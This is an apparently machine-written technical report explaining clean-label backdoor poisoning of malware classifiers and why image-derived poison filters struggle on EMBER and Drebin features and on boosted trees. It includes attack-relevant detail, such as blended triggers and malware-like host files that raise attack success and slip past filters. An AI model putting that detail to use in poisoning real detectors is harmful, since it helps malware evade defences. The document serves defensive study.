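# Why backdoor filters built for images falter on tabular and binary malware features

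## What is a poisoned malware training set, and how is a filter scored?

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through the examples it learns from. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants examples that share a hidden pattern, so that the trained model gives the answer the attacker wants whenever the pattern appears and behaves normally otherwise. Most backdoor research concerns image recognition, as do the best-known defences. Two of these, spectral signatures and activation clustering, search for planted samples among the values an image network computes in its inner layers. Researchers have also used the isolation forest, a general anomaly detector, for the same purpose. Malware detectors are vulnerable to the same attack, but they often learn from tables of measurements instead of images, and many have no inner layers to search.

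### How the poison gets in

A static malware detector judges a program from properties of its file, without running it. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) say that training one takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs. Harmless software is harder for vendors to cover than malware because it varies so much (in-house tools, many versions of one popular product, programs built with different compilers). So vendors take in files from crowdsourced threat feeds, to which anyone can upload, including attackers.

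An uploader usually can't choose a file's label, because labels come from antivirus engines, by some rule of agreement. In *EMBER*, which became a standard collection of data on Windows programs, Anderson and Roth (2018) counted a file as malicious if more than 40 engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and as benign if none did. In the newest edition, *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) label a file malicious if at least five unrelated engines flag it, and benign only if it is still clean in a scan at least 30 days after its first upload. They wait because engines can miss malware at first, and they also collected 6,315 files that no engine flagged initially but enough engines flagged later.

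In clean-label poisoning, an attacker who does not control the labels plants correctly labelled files in the training set. The planted files are benign programs that carry the backdoor trigger, and the antivirus engines correctly label them benign. The trigger is a set of feature values that the poisoned model learns to associate with the benign class. Once the vendor has trained on the feed, the attacker releases malware with the same values. Severi and colleagues checked the labelling step by running altered benign programs in a sandbox and scanning them with two commercial antivirus engines, and none of the programs lost its benign label.

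The effect is easiest to see in a linear model, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features a program has, and flags the program if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a piece of malware scores 3.5. If training on the planted files gives the trigger's features weights that add up to −3, adding the trigger lowers the malware's score to 0.5, and it isn't flagged. Programs without the trigger score about the same as before, so an ordinary test on clean files doesn't reveal the backdoor.

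The usual measure of this damage is the attack success rate, the share of malware that the model detects without the trigger but passes as benign with it. Severi and colleagues planted 6,000 files in a training set of 600,000, using a trigger of 8 features out of 2,351. In the setting most favourable to the attacker, the attack success rate was above 97%, while the false-positive rate (the share of benign files the model calls malicious) rose by less than 0.1 percentage points. When they allowed only features that can be altered in a real program, the same number of poisoned files gave success rates between about 17% and 44% on the same type of model, depending on the trigger. Even at these lower rates, an outsider can get some malware past a vendor's detector by adding the trigger.

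### What the detector gets to see

EMBER is both a dataset and a method for turning a Windows program into a fixed-length row of numbers. The original row had 2,351 numbers. Version 2 has 2,381, and the main change, according to *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022), was a group of features for the file's data directories, the entries that point to its tables of imports, resources and so on. Version 3, which came with EMBER2024, has 2,568. Its new columns include some for the file's digital signature and 88 for errors and warnings from parsing the file. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still treats EMBER as a standard feature definition and uses a classifier trained on the 2018 edition.

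A row mixes different kinds of numbers, ranging from fractions below one to values above a billion. One block of 256 columns gives each possible byte value's share of the file, and another 256 combine byte values with entropy, a measure of how random a stretch of the file looks. Other columns hold plain counts and sizes. The sample record that Anderson and Roth print describes a file of 33,334 bytes with 41 imported functions, 170 readable strings and a timestamp of 1,365,446,976.

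Names can't each have their own column, because the number of possible names is unlimited. EMBER therefore hashes them, using a fixed function to assign each name to one of a limited number of columns (1,024 for imported functions). Different names can share a column, so a large value there is hard to trace back to anything in the program.

Drebin, the corresponding format for Android apps, records which text strings an app contains. In *Drebin* (2014), Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues extract eight sets of strings from each app. Four come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares the hardware and permissions it needs, the names of its components, and the system messages it listens for. The other four come from the code: restricted system calls, the permissions those calls actually use, suspicious calls, and network addresses. Every distinct string in the collection becomes a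 column, which gives roughly 545,000 columns, and an app gets a 1 in the columns for the strings it contains and a 0 everywhere else. All columns therefore have the same scale, and nearly all of an app's values are 0 because any one app contains only a tiny part of all those strings. The dataset holds 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones, collected between 2010 and 2012.

The usual model for EMBER is a set of gradient-boosted trees, commonly implemented with LightGBM. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Anderson and Roth trained LightGBM with default settings, 100 trees of up to 31 leaves each, and it detected about 93% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Severi and colleagues also trained a small four-layer neural network on the same features. The original model for Drebin is a linear support vector machine (SVM),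 a weighted sum like the one above, with weights chosen to separate the two classes by the widest possible margin. It detected 94% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. Of these models, only the neural network has a latent representation, which is the set of values a network computes for a sample in a hidden layer.

An attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to a model's prediction. SHAP values, which are common in this literature, divide a prediction among the features. Here, positive values push the prediction towards "malware" and negative ones towards "benign".

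### Rare-value and blended triggers

How conspicuous a poisoned file is depends heavily on the values in its trigger. A rare-value trigger uses values that seldom occur in clean benign files, either individually or in combination. For example, an app might ask for a set of permissions that almost no other harmless app in the collection asks for together, so it has few neighbours even if each permission is common. A blended trigger uses values that already occur together in many clean benign files, as if the app asked only for network access and vibration.

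Severi and colleagues found that three or four features were enough to distinguish some of their triggers from every clean file in the data. But their blended triggers on Windows programs had up to 32 features and still matched hundreds or thousands of clean files.

Blending tends to weaken the attack, since the clean files around the poisoned ones then offset some of their influence on the model. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, kept the trigger's features fixed and changed only the values. With poison planted in randomly chosen benign files from EMBER 2018, a rare-value trigger reached an attack success rate of 78% and a blended one 47%. Those are means of three runs with a wide spread, and the gap was narrower when the poison was planted in benign files that resembled malware.

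### Counting what a filter removes

A filter removes suspicious samples from the training set before the final training run. Under clean-label poisoning it can skip the malware, because a defender can assume the poison lies within the benign class, as Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*. In this report, *p* is the poisoned share of that class. Papers usually report poison as a share of the whole training set, which gives a smaller figure than *p*. The 6,000 planted files above were 1% of the training set but about 2% of its benign half.

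Poison recall, *d*, is the share of poisoned samples that the filter removes. The false-removal rate, *f*, is the share of clean benign samples that it removes. This differs from the detector's false-positive rate, which is the share of benign files that the finished model misclassifies as malicious. Lift is *d*/*f*, and a lift of 1 means that the filter does no better than random removal. Many filters also have a removal budget, *b*, which is a fixed share of samples to discard whether or not any are poisoned. Utomo and colleagues set *b* at 2% for spectral signatures; in the 2020 experiments it was 15%.

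The model trains on what remains, so the poison share after filtering matters more than the haul:

$$p_{\text{left}} = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

The denominator, 1 − *b*, is the share of the benign class that survives. The poison share therefore rises whenever *d* is smaller than *b*. Since *b* is a weighted average of *d* and *f*, this happens exactly when *d* is smaller than *f*, or equivalently when the lift is below 1.

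Take an invented benign class of 100,000 files, 2,000 of them poisoned, and four imaginary filters.

| Filter | Poisoned files removed | Clean files removed | *d* | *f* | Lift | Poison share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,900 | 4,900 | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.11% |
| B | 20 | 49 | 1% | 0.05% | 20 | 1.98% |
| C (random) | 300 | 14,700 | 15% | 15% | 1 | 2.00% |
| D | 150 | 14,850 | 7.5% | 15.2% | 0.49 | 2.18% |

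Filter D deleted 150 poisoned files but left the training set with a higher concentration of poison than before. Having fewer poisoned files may still help, since the model's behaviour may depend on their number as well as their share, but random deletion would have removed twice as many for the same budget. Filter B is useless despite having the best lift of the four. Lift therefore shows whether a filter is picking up any signal, but you need *d* to judge whether that signal is enough to protect the model.

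A filter probably has to remove a large share of the poison to stop an attack. In the experiments by Severi and colleagues that most favored the attacker, reducing the poison from 1% of the training set to 0.25% still produced a model that missed more than half of the malware carrying the trigger. A filter with a poison recall of 75% would make about the same reduction. The better evaluations therefore retrain the model after filtering and measure the attack success rate again.

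The budget also limits *d*. If 5% of the benign class is poisoned and the filter may discard only 2% of that class, *d* can't exceed 40%, however good the ranking.

All of these numbers come from experiments in which the researchers planted the poison themselves and so knew where it was. A vendor with a real feed knows only *b*. Working out *d* or *f* would require experts to establish which files are clean, and Severi and colleagues list the expense of that work as one of the main ways security data differs from images or text.

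### What a false removal costs

Even filter A, which is very good, removed 4,900 clean files to catch 1,900 poisoned ones. That might be acceptable in image recognition, where a few thousand more ordinary photographs are presumably easy to get, but benign software is harder to replace. A filter that looks for unusual samples will tend to remove in-house accounting tools, drivers for obscure laboratory equipment, and programs built with rare compilers. Vendors had trouble collecting these files in the first place, and removing them leaves the model with fewer examples from which to learn that such programs are benign.

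The likely result is false alarms, and vendors can tolerate very few. Severi and colleagues note that a false positive directly disrupts a customer's work and usually calls for a prompt investigation. Joyce and colleagues write that many malware-detection tasks need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even at that rate, a vendor that scans a million clean files raises up to a thousand false alarms, and a filter that adds 0.1 percentage points roughly doubles that number. AV-Comparatives (2025), a testing organisation, warns that even a detection rule that wrongly flags only a few rare files can cause a major false alarm.

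The false-removal rate measures only part of this because it is an average. A filter that discards 5% of clean files evenly across all kinds of software probably does little harm, but another filter with the same rate may have deleted every example of a small category. If the test set contains only a few programs of that kind, the loss would barely affect the test results.

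## How do the three filters decide which samples to remove?

All three filters compare the samples of a class with one another and remove those that stand apart, so none needs a trusted set of clean files. Spectral signatures measures how far a sample is from the class average along one direction. Activation clustering splits the class into two groups and then tests whether one of them is poison. The isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate a sample from the others.

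### Spectral signatures

A hidden layer with 64 units turns each sample into 64 numbers, so the samples of a class form a cloud of points in 64 dimensions. If planted samples have similar representations and lie some way from the rest, they stretch the cloud towards themselves. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore find the direction in which the cloud is longest and remove the samples farthest out along it:

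1. Train a network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Record the latent representation $r_i$ of every sample in one class, and subtract the class mean $\bar r$ from each.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector $v$. This is the direction, one unit long, along which the samples vary most.
4. Score each sample by its squared projection, $\tau_i = ((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v)^2$, which is its squared distance from the mean in that direction.
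5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have planted by the defender's estimate.
6. Do the same for every other class, then train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The defender has to supply the estimate in step 5. The filter doesn't check whether a class contains any poison, so it removes the same number of samples from a clean class as from a poisoned one.

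Whether the filter finds the poison depends on what stretches the cloud most. Let *e* be the poisoned share of the class (the *p* of the scoring formula), and let *D* be the vector from the mean of the clean samples to the mean of the poisoned ones. Each group also has a covariance matrix, *C*, which records how much its samples vary in every direction. The covariance of the whole class is then

$$C_{\text{class}} = (1-e)\,C_{\text{clean}} + e\,C_{\text{poison}} + e(1-e)\,DD^{T}$$

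The first two terms are the variation within the groups, and the third is the variation between their centres. The class mean lies a fraction *e* of the way from the clean centre to the poisoned one, so it is *eD* from the clean centre and (1 − *e*)*D* from the poisoned centre. The weighted average of the squared distances is (1 − *e*)*e*²*D*² + *e*(1 − *e*)²*D*² = *e*(1 − *e*)*D*².

Along any direction *u* of length one, the variance of the class is

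$$u^{T}\big[(1-e)\,C_{\text{clean}} + e\,C_{\text{poison}}\big]u \;+\; e(1-e)\,(D\cdot u)^2$$

Write λ for the largest value the first part can take. This is the largest natural variance, and when *e* is small it is roughly the clean class's own. The second part is largest when *u* points along *D*, where it equals *e*(1 − *e*)|*D*|². Suppose that the samples within each group hardly vary along *D*. Then the poison sets the top direction only if

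$$e(1-e)\,|D|^2 > \lambda$$

If it falls short, *v* follows whatever makes clean samples differ most from one another. (When there is already some natural variation along *D*, the poison only has to make up the difference between that and λ. But clean samples then score highly in the same direction, and the two groups overlap more.)

When the poison sets the direction, the scores separate the two groups well. If 2% of the class is poisoned, the distance from the class mean averages 98% of the gap between the poisoned and clean means for poisoned samples, and 2% for clean ones. When the poison doesn't set the direction, clean samples at the two ends of the class's natural range score highest. Poisoned samples near the middle of that range score below average, so the filter removes fewer of them than random deletion would, and its lift falls below 1.

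Tran and colleagues give a stricter condition, under which the filter is sure to work. They call the clean and poisoned groups ε-spectrally separable, where ε is the poisoned share and below one half, if there is a threshold *t* with two properties. Fewer than a share ε of the clean samples lie farther than *t* from the class mean along *v*, and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned samples lie closer than *t*. Their lemma is that this holds if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction and

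$$|D|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

A defender who cuts at *t* therefore gets a poison recall above 1 − ε and a false-removal rate below ε. With 5% poison, the cut removes more than 95% of the poisoned samples and less than 5% of the clean ones, which is a lift of at least 19. The lemma applies to whole distributions. For a finite training set with enough samples, the constant 6 becomes 10, ε has to be below one quarter, and the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 90%. The authors say the constants are somewhat arbitrary. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a filter can also succeed with a smaller gap.

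Both thresholds rise quickly as the poison gets rarer. The table gives the required gap |*D*| in standard deviations along the direction in which the samples naturally vary most (so λ = σ²).

| Poisoned share of the class | Gap needed to set the top direction | Gap at which the lemma applies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 2% | 7.1 | 17.3 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 24.5 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 77.5 |

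The malware attack described earlier belongs in the 2% row. Attacks on other kinds of model also succeed with little poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which studies the filter on models that process program code, reports a 100% attack success rate with 1% of the data poisoned. A defender can't make the attacker poison more samples, but can try to lower λ by rescaling the data first, as a later variant called SPECTRE does.

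### How spectral signatures did on images

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They took images from one class (e.g. aeroplanes), drew a small mark on them, such as a single pixel or an X, and added them to the training set labelled as the target class (e.g. birds). They added 250 or 500 images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class. They then trained ResNets, a standard type of network, which classified between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images as the target class.

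In nine of the sixteen runs in the main results, one pass of the filter removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the network put marked images in the target class as often as a network trained without poison, to within a percentage point. The worst run left 57 of 250 poisoned images in place, a poison recall of 77%, and the next worst left 24 of 250. These two runs also had the weakest backdoors, with success rates of 74% and 83% before filtering. This fits the theory, since a network that has learned a trigger only weakly should move the samples that carry it less. This pattern is a problem for malware defence, because blended triggers tend to produce weaker backdoors that still let some malware through.

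The singular values show the stretching because they measure how far the representations spread along each direction, listed from largest to smallest. For clean birds, the first two were 1,194 and 1,116. With poisoned aeroplanes among the birds, the first three were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The poison had added a new largest value, and the original two had moved down one place almost unchanged. The same happened when the researchers put poisoned cars among the cats.

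Tran and colleagues couldn't detect the poison when they ran the same calculation on the raw images, even after they switched off the random flips and shifts that move the mark around during training. Photographs of birds differ so much in their pixels that λ is very large, and a small mark adds little to |*D*|. Training a network to classify the images tends to amplify the mark, because the mark alone predicts the label, so the gap grows relative to the other variation in the hidden layers. The direction still mattered in those layers, since clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily when the researchers compared only the overall length of each representation.

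Two features of the experiments make the method look a little better than it is. The filter worked on many of the later layers, but the published results come from the layer that removed the most poisoned images on average, and a vendor who doesn't know which samples are poisoned can't choose a layer that way. False removals also do less harm here than they would with benign software. At the 10% rate, the algorithm as published discards 750 of the 5,000 images in a class that contains no poison, but accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%.

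Two referees, in reviews published by NIPS, asked how the filter in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) would handle a clean class containing several distinct subpopulations, as a class of mammals would. The paper does include a test of this kind. The researchers merged cats and dogs into a class of pets and poisoned it with cars, and the filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. After reading the authors' reply, one referee still objected that the researchers hadn't tested strongly divided classes or harmless outliers. A class of cats and dogs is indeed a mild test compared with the variety in a benign software collection.

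The filter did much worse against a later image attack, introduced in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), in which the poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger. The experimenters gave the filter the poisoned class and let it flag 135 images, although the class contained only 100 poisoned ones. It found none of the poisoned images in most pairs of classes and almost half in the best pair. The paper attributes this to the representations, which barely separated poisoned images from clean ones.

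### Activation clustering

Activation clustering also examines the network's latent representations, or activations, but looks for a second group instead of a direction of high variance. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reason that a poisoned network can put a clean image and a marked one in the same class for different reasons, and that this difference should be visible in the activations.

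The defender trains the network on the untrusted data, runs every training sample through it, and records the activations of the last hidden layer. For each class separately, the defender first reduces each sample's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent sources of variation. Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows, so clustering works better after this reduction. Using six or fourteen components gave about the same results as ten.

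The next step is 2-means, the two-cluster form of k-means, a standard clustering method. It places two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats until nothing changes. (Some malware experiments instead use HDBSCAN, which groups samples by density.) The goal is to minimise the samples' squared distances from their centres. Dividing a class exactly into clean and poisoned samples lowers the mean squared distance by *e*(1 − *e*)|*D*|². Cutting a bell-shaped clean class in half across its longest direction lowers it by about 0.64λ. Roughly, the poisoned samples form their own cluster only if the first reduction is larger than the second. (ICA usually rescales the data, in which case *D* and λ are the values after rescaling.) The constant in this condition is less demanding than the one for spectral signatures, but the dependence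 on the poisoned share is the same. Going from 10% poison to 2% means that |*D*|² has to be 4.6 times as large.

2-means always returns two clusters, even on clean data, so the defender needs another test to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three such tests.

The test that needs the least computation compares the relative sizes of the clusters. In experiments, clean classes usually split roughly in half, and at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15. If the defender believes an attacker could have planted at most, say, 20% of a class, any cluster smaller than that is suspect.

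The silhouette score measures how well two clusters describe the data by comparing each sample's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the other. It approaches 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, and is near 0 when they overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned, and its smaller cluster as the poison, if the class scores above a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. This leaves little margin, because no clean class scored above 0.11 but two of the ten poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

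The third test takes longer and was the most reliable. The defender removes a cluster, trains a new model without it, and uses that model to classify the removed samples. Let *l* be the number it assigns to the class they were labelled with, and *m* the number it assigns to the most common other class. If *l*/*m* is below 1, the labels were probably wrong and the cluster is poison. In the experiments, the ratio was between 0 and 0.13 for poisoned clusters and between 3.5 and 315 for clean ones, so any threshold between 0.13 and 3.5 would have separated them.

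A defender who has identified the poisoned samples can either delete them and retrain from scratch, as with spectral signatures, or restore their original labels and continue training. In one experiment, continuing training took 14 passes through the repaired samples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and one text dataset. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they inverted some pixels in the corner of images of one digit and labelled those images as the next digit up. With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy, and the results were nearly identical at 15% and 33%. For LISA, a set of traffic signs, they added an image of a sticky note to stop signs and labelled the signs as speed limits. Accuracy was 100% at both 15% and 33% poison.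 It was also 100% for film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, where the trigger was a signature at the end of the text and 10% of the negative class was poisoned.

They too tried the method on raw pixels, and at 10% poison on MNIST its accuracy fell to 58.6%, whereas a filter that removed nothing would have been 90% accurate. The F1 score, which averages recall with the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, was 15.8%, compared with 99.96% in the hidden layer. At 33% poison, accuracy on raw pixels rose to 90.8%, since a large enough group of poisoned samples is easier to find even in a poor representation.

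The method was still 99.9% accurate when Chen and colleagues combined 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and added poison from three other digits. They suspect that the network never learned to tell the 7s, 8s and 9s apart very well because it didn't need to. If so, training on a broad class may hide some of its natural variety, which would help both filters. But all of these tests used poison shares of at least 10%. On the traffic signs, they couldn't get the backdoor to work at 10% or below, so they had no smaller attack to detect.

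### The isolation forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the isolation forest in 2008 to find unusual rows in a table, whereas the other two filters came from image work. Researchers have since applied it in many fields. *Hybrid Isolation Forest* (2017), for instance, adapts it to detect intrusions in computer networks, and *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes later versions that handle images by first converting them with a neural network. The original is still a standard baseline for tables. Szalai and Horváth (2026) found in *RIFT* that it was about as accurate as their own new method on a set of benchmark datasets.

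The forest is a collection of random trees. To build one, the algorithm draws a small random subsample of the data and does the following:

1. Choose a feature at random, with equal chances for all.
2. Choose a cut at random between the smallest and the largest value of that feature among the samples present.
3. Send the samples below the cut one way and the rest the other way.
4. Repeat on each side until a sample is alone, the remaining samples are identical, or the tree reaches a depth limit.

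An isolation tree is built without using the labels. Its features and cuts are random, whereas those of an ordinary decision tree are chosen to separate the classes, as Cao and colleagues point out. A sample far from the others tends to end up alone after a few cuts, because a random cut is likely to fall in the empty space around it. A sample's path length, *h*(*x*), is the number of cuts between the top of the tree and the place where the sample ends up.

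To turn path lengths into scores, the algorithm averages them over all the trees and divides by the average path length to expect in a random tree. For a subsample of ψ samples this normalising constant is

$$c(\psi) = 2H_{\psi-1} - \frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi}$$

where $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, and the anomaly score is

$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(\psi)}$$

A sample with a path of average length scores 0.5, and the score approaches 1 as the path gets shorter. Hîji's university lecture slides, *Anomaly Detection*, list the usual settings as 100 trees, subsamples of 256 and a depth limit of 8. With these settings the constant is about 10.2, so a sample whose path length averages 4 across the trees scores 0.76, and one that averages 12 scores 0.44. If a tree reaches its depth limit with several samples still together, the standard algorithm adds to their path length an estimate of the cuts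 still needed to separate them. As with spectral signatures, the defender decides how many of the top-scoring samples to remove.

Szalai and Horváth restate an exact formula for the average path length for a single feature in trees without a depth limit. If five samples have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the first cut has a 70% chance of falling between 3 and 10, which isolates the 10. The formula gives an average of 1.3 cuts to isolate the 10 and 3.4 to isolate the 2.

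Now suppose an attacker has planted five samples with nearly the same value: 10, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4. The first cut still tends to separate them from the rest, but further cuts have to separate them from one another. The sample at 10 now needs 3.4 cuts, the same as the ordinary sample at 2, and no longer looks unusual. Hîji calls this masking, meaning that there are too many anomalies for the model to detect. The usual remedy is to use small subsamples, which break up such groups. But if 2% of a class is poisoned, a subsample of 256 still contains about five poisoned samples. They make up a far smaller share of the subsample than in this example, so masking should be weaker, but it still lengthens their paths.

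### What the filters assume

The three methods rest on four assumptions about the data, but not all of them need all four.

| Assumption | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a learned representation | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| The poison forms one compact group | Needed | Needed | Harmful if the group is large |
| The poison is a large enough share of the class | Needed | Needed | Harmful, because of masking |
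| The clean class is fairly uniform | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The first two filters can run on raw features, as both papers did with pixels, but then nothing has amplified the trigger. The isolation forest normally works on raw features, so any advantage must come from trigger values that are already unusual in the data.

Clean-label poisoned samples are less likely to form a compact cluster. They share a trigger, but each is otherwise an ordinary benign program. Unless the network weights the trigger much more heavily than the rest of the file, the poisoned samples will be about as scattered as the clean ones around them.

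An uneven clean class affects all three filters. It raises λ for spectral signatures and can lead 2-means to split the samples along a division unrelated to poison. The isolation forest can isolate a rare but harmless program as easily as a poisoned one.

Both image papers also rely on wrong labels, which clean-label malware poisoning doesn't produce. Tran and colleagues attribute the strong signal in the hidden layers to the trigger changing an image's label. Chen and colleagues suggest that poisoned images stay close to their original class, which the network already has to distinguish from the target class. But a benign program with a trigger has no other class to resemble. The retraining test, which was the most reliable way to identify a bad cluster, is likely to fail outright here. A model trained without the planted files would still classify most of them as benign, because they are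 benign, so the test would pass the cluster as clean.

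## What can a filter examine when the detector is a set of decision trees?

LightGBM has no hidden layers, so a vendor who wants to use spectral signatures or activation clustering with it has to run the filter on something other than activations.

### How boosted trees reach a prediction

Each tree works like a flowchart. Every branching point, or split, compares one feature with a threshold (e.g. more than 20 imported functions?) and sends the file one way or the other, until the file reaches an endpoint, or leaf. Each leaf holds one number. The score of a file *x* is a starting value γ plus the numbers from the leaves it reaches in all *T* trees:

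$$F(x) = \gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \theta_t(x)$$

A logistic function turns this score into a probability of malware. A score of 0 corresponds to 50%, and a score of 3 to about 95%.

Training sets these numbers to correct the errors of the earlier trees. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, give the general rule for a leaf's number. With the usual loss function for two classes, it becomes

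$$\theta = \eta\,\frac{\sum_i (y_i - p_i)}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \kappa}$$

The sums run over the training files in the leaf. The label *y* is 1 for malware and 0 for benign, *p* is the probability of malware according to the earlier trees, η is a learning rate (often 0.1), and κ is an optional constant that damps extreme values. Suppose a leaf holds 100 benign files, each with *p* = 0.2, and κ is 0. The leaf's number is then −0.1 × 20/16 = −0.125.

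Each leaf contributes little to the total score, so a trigger must move a malware sample to a different leaf in many trees to lower its score from 3 to 0. If each move changes a tree's contribution from +0.125 to −0.125, twelve moves are enough. In a model of 100 trees, the sample can stay in the same leaf in the other 88.

A trigger can be much more visible in a neural network than in boosted trees. A hidden unit adds up many weighted inputs, and training can set the weights so that the trigger's features together produce a large value there. The image filters depend on this amplification, and boosted trees have no step where it could happen. Each split tests one feature and has two outcomes, however far the value lies beyond the threshold. Several splits in a row can pick out a combination of trigger features, but they lead only to a leaf with a small value, which the model adds to the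 values from the other trees.

The training rule also suggests why the choice of host file matters. If the earlier trees already recognise a file as benign, little error remains, so a new split on the trigger gains little from that file. Benign files that resemble malware leave more error to correct. This probably helps explain why Utomo and colleagues' blended trigger on EMBER 2018 had an attack success rate of 47% in randomly chosen hosts but 87% in malware-like ones.

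Other defences designed for networks run into the same obstacle. In their 2024 mitigation paper, Severi and colleagues tried Selective Amnesia, which makes a model forget its task by training it further on random labels and then restores it with clean data. They could test it only on a neural network, because boosted trees have no well-defined way to continue training like this. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) attacked three neural networks and XGBoost, another implementation of boosted trees, but they reported results for two network defences, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, only on the three networks.

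### Raw features

The simplest substitute is the file's own row of features. It keeps everything the detector could have used and doesn't depend on a model, but irrelevant features count as much as important ones.

Tajalli and colleagues poisoned a census dataset and a forest-cover dataset with triggers that kept the altered records close to the most common values, and changed those records' labels to the target class. An isolation forest flagged 2% of the records in each dataset, but caught none of the 520 poisoned records in the census data and none of the 9,296 in the forest-cover data. Removing 2% at random would have caught about 10 and 186.

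A defender can first discard most of the irrelevant features. Severi and colleagues (2020) and Utomo and colleagues both did this when they filtered data for LightGBM using only 32 selected features. This makes some triggers much easier to find, but it doesn't provide a learned representation.

### The leaves a file reaches

Each trained tree assigns a file to one of its leaves. With 100 trees of 31 leaves each, a defender can record these assignments as 3,100 yes/no columns, of which exactly 100 are "yes" for any file. Brophy and colleagues call a weighted version of this vector the model's learned representation and compare it to the output of a network's next-to-last layer.

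The comparison is fair up to a point. Training chose the splits, so features that the model never tests drop out. Units of measurement drop out too, because only the side of the threshold matters. But the vector doesn't record how far a value lies from the threshold or how much a leaf's number affects the score. (Yes/no columns also cause trouble of their own for all three filters, as Drebin's do.)

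Three small trees with four leaves each show the main difficulty. Tree 1 splits on file size and the number of imports. Tree 2 first tests a trigger feature. Every file with the trigger goes to leaf 4, and the rest go to leaves 1 to 3 according to entropy and imports. Tree 3 splits on entropy and on whether the file is digitally signed. The attacker plants the trigger in two benign programs, a small accounting tool and a large signed driver.

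| File | Leaf in tree 1 | Leaf in tree 2 | Leaf in tree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting tool, clean | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Accounting tool, poisoned | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Driver, clean | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Driver, poisoned | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Each tree in which two files reach different leaves adds 2 to the squared distance between their vectors. The squared distance between the two clean programs is therefore 6, and the trigger reduces it to 4. But the squared distance between the poisoned accounting tool and its clean version is only 2. A clustering algorithm using these distances would be more likely to group the poisoned tool with other accounting tools than with the poisoned driver.

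Suppose that in a model of 100 trees, the trigger alone decides the leaf in *k* trees, and two unrelated benign programs share a leaf in a fifth of the others. If both programs are poisoned, they share *k* + 0.2(100 − *k*) leaves with each other, while each shares 100 − *k* with its own clean version. The poisoned files are therefore closer to each other than to their clean versions only if *k* is at least 45, but by the rough calculation above, a backdoor can work with twelve such trees. Real trees probably separate the poisoned files further, because they often split on other features before the trigger, which spreads the files over several leaves even in a tree that tests for it.

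Spectral signatures has a similar problem. Let *D* be the difference between the average clean vector and the average poisoned one. Each tree adds at most 2 to |*D*|², so |*D*|² can't exceed 200 with 100 trees. If 2% of the class is poisoned, the variance due to the poison, *e*(1 − *e*)|*D*|², is at most 3.92. If the clean class consists of two equally common kinds of program, each tree that sends the two kinds to different leaves adds 0.5 to the natural variance along one direction. Eight such trees are enough to exceed the poison's maximum variance. If the trigger determines the leaf in only twelve trees, that maximum falls to 0.47, and one such tree is enough. A network's hidden layer has no similar limit, because its activations can grow.

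Brophy and colleagues divide each leaf's entry by the number of training files in the leaf. This makes sense for explaining a prediction but probably wouldn't help a filter. A leaf with 20 unusual drivers would get 300 times the weight of a leaf with 6,000 planted files, which would direct the filter toward the kind of clean software that a vendor most needs to keep.

I found no test of leaf vectors as a poison filter on malware data. The case against them therefore rests on arithmetic like this, which would not apply to a trigger that dominated most of the trees.

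### Tree outputs and attributions

A defender could record the number each tree's leaf contributes instead of the leaf's identity, which gives 100 values per file. This keeps the size of each contribution, but files that reach different leaves with similar numbers now look alike. Clean-label poisoning makes that likely. The accounting tool is benign, so its usual leaf in tree 2 might already contribute −0.12. If the trigger moves it to a leaf with −0.125, the recorded value changes by only 0.005. The trigger could change the value far more for a piece of malware, but the training set contains no malware with the trigger.

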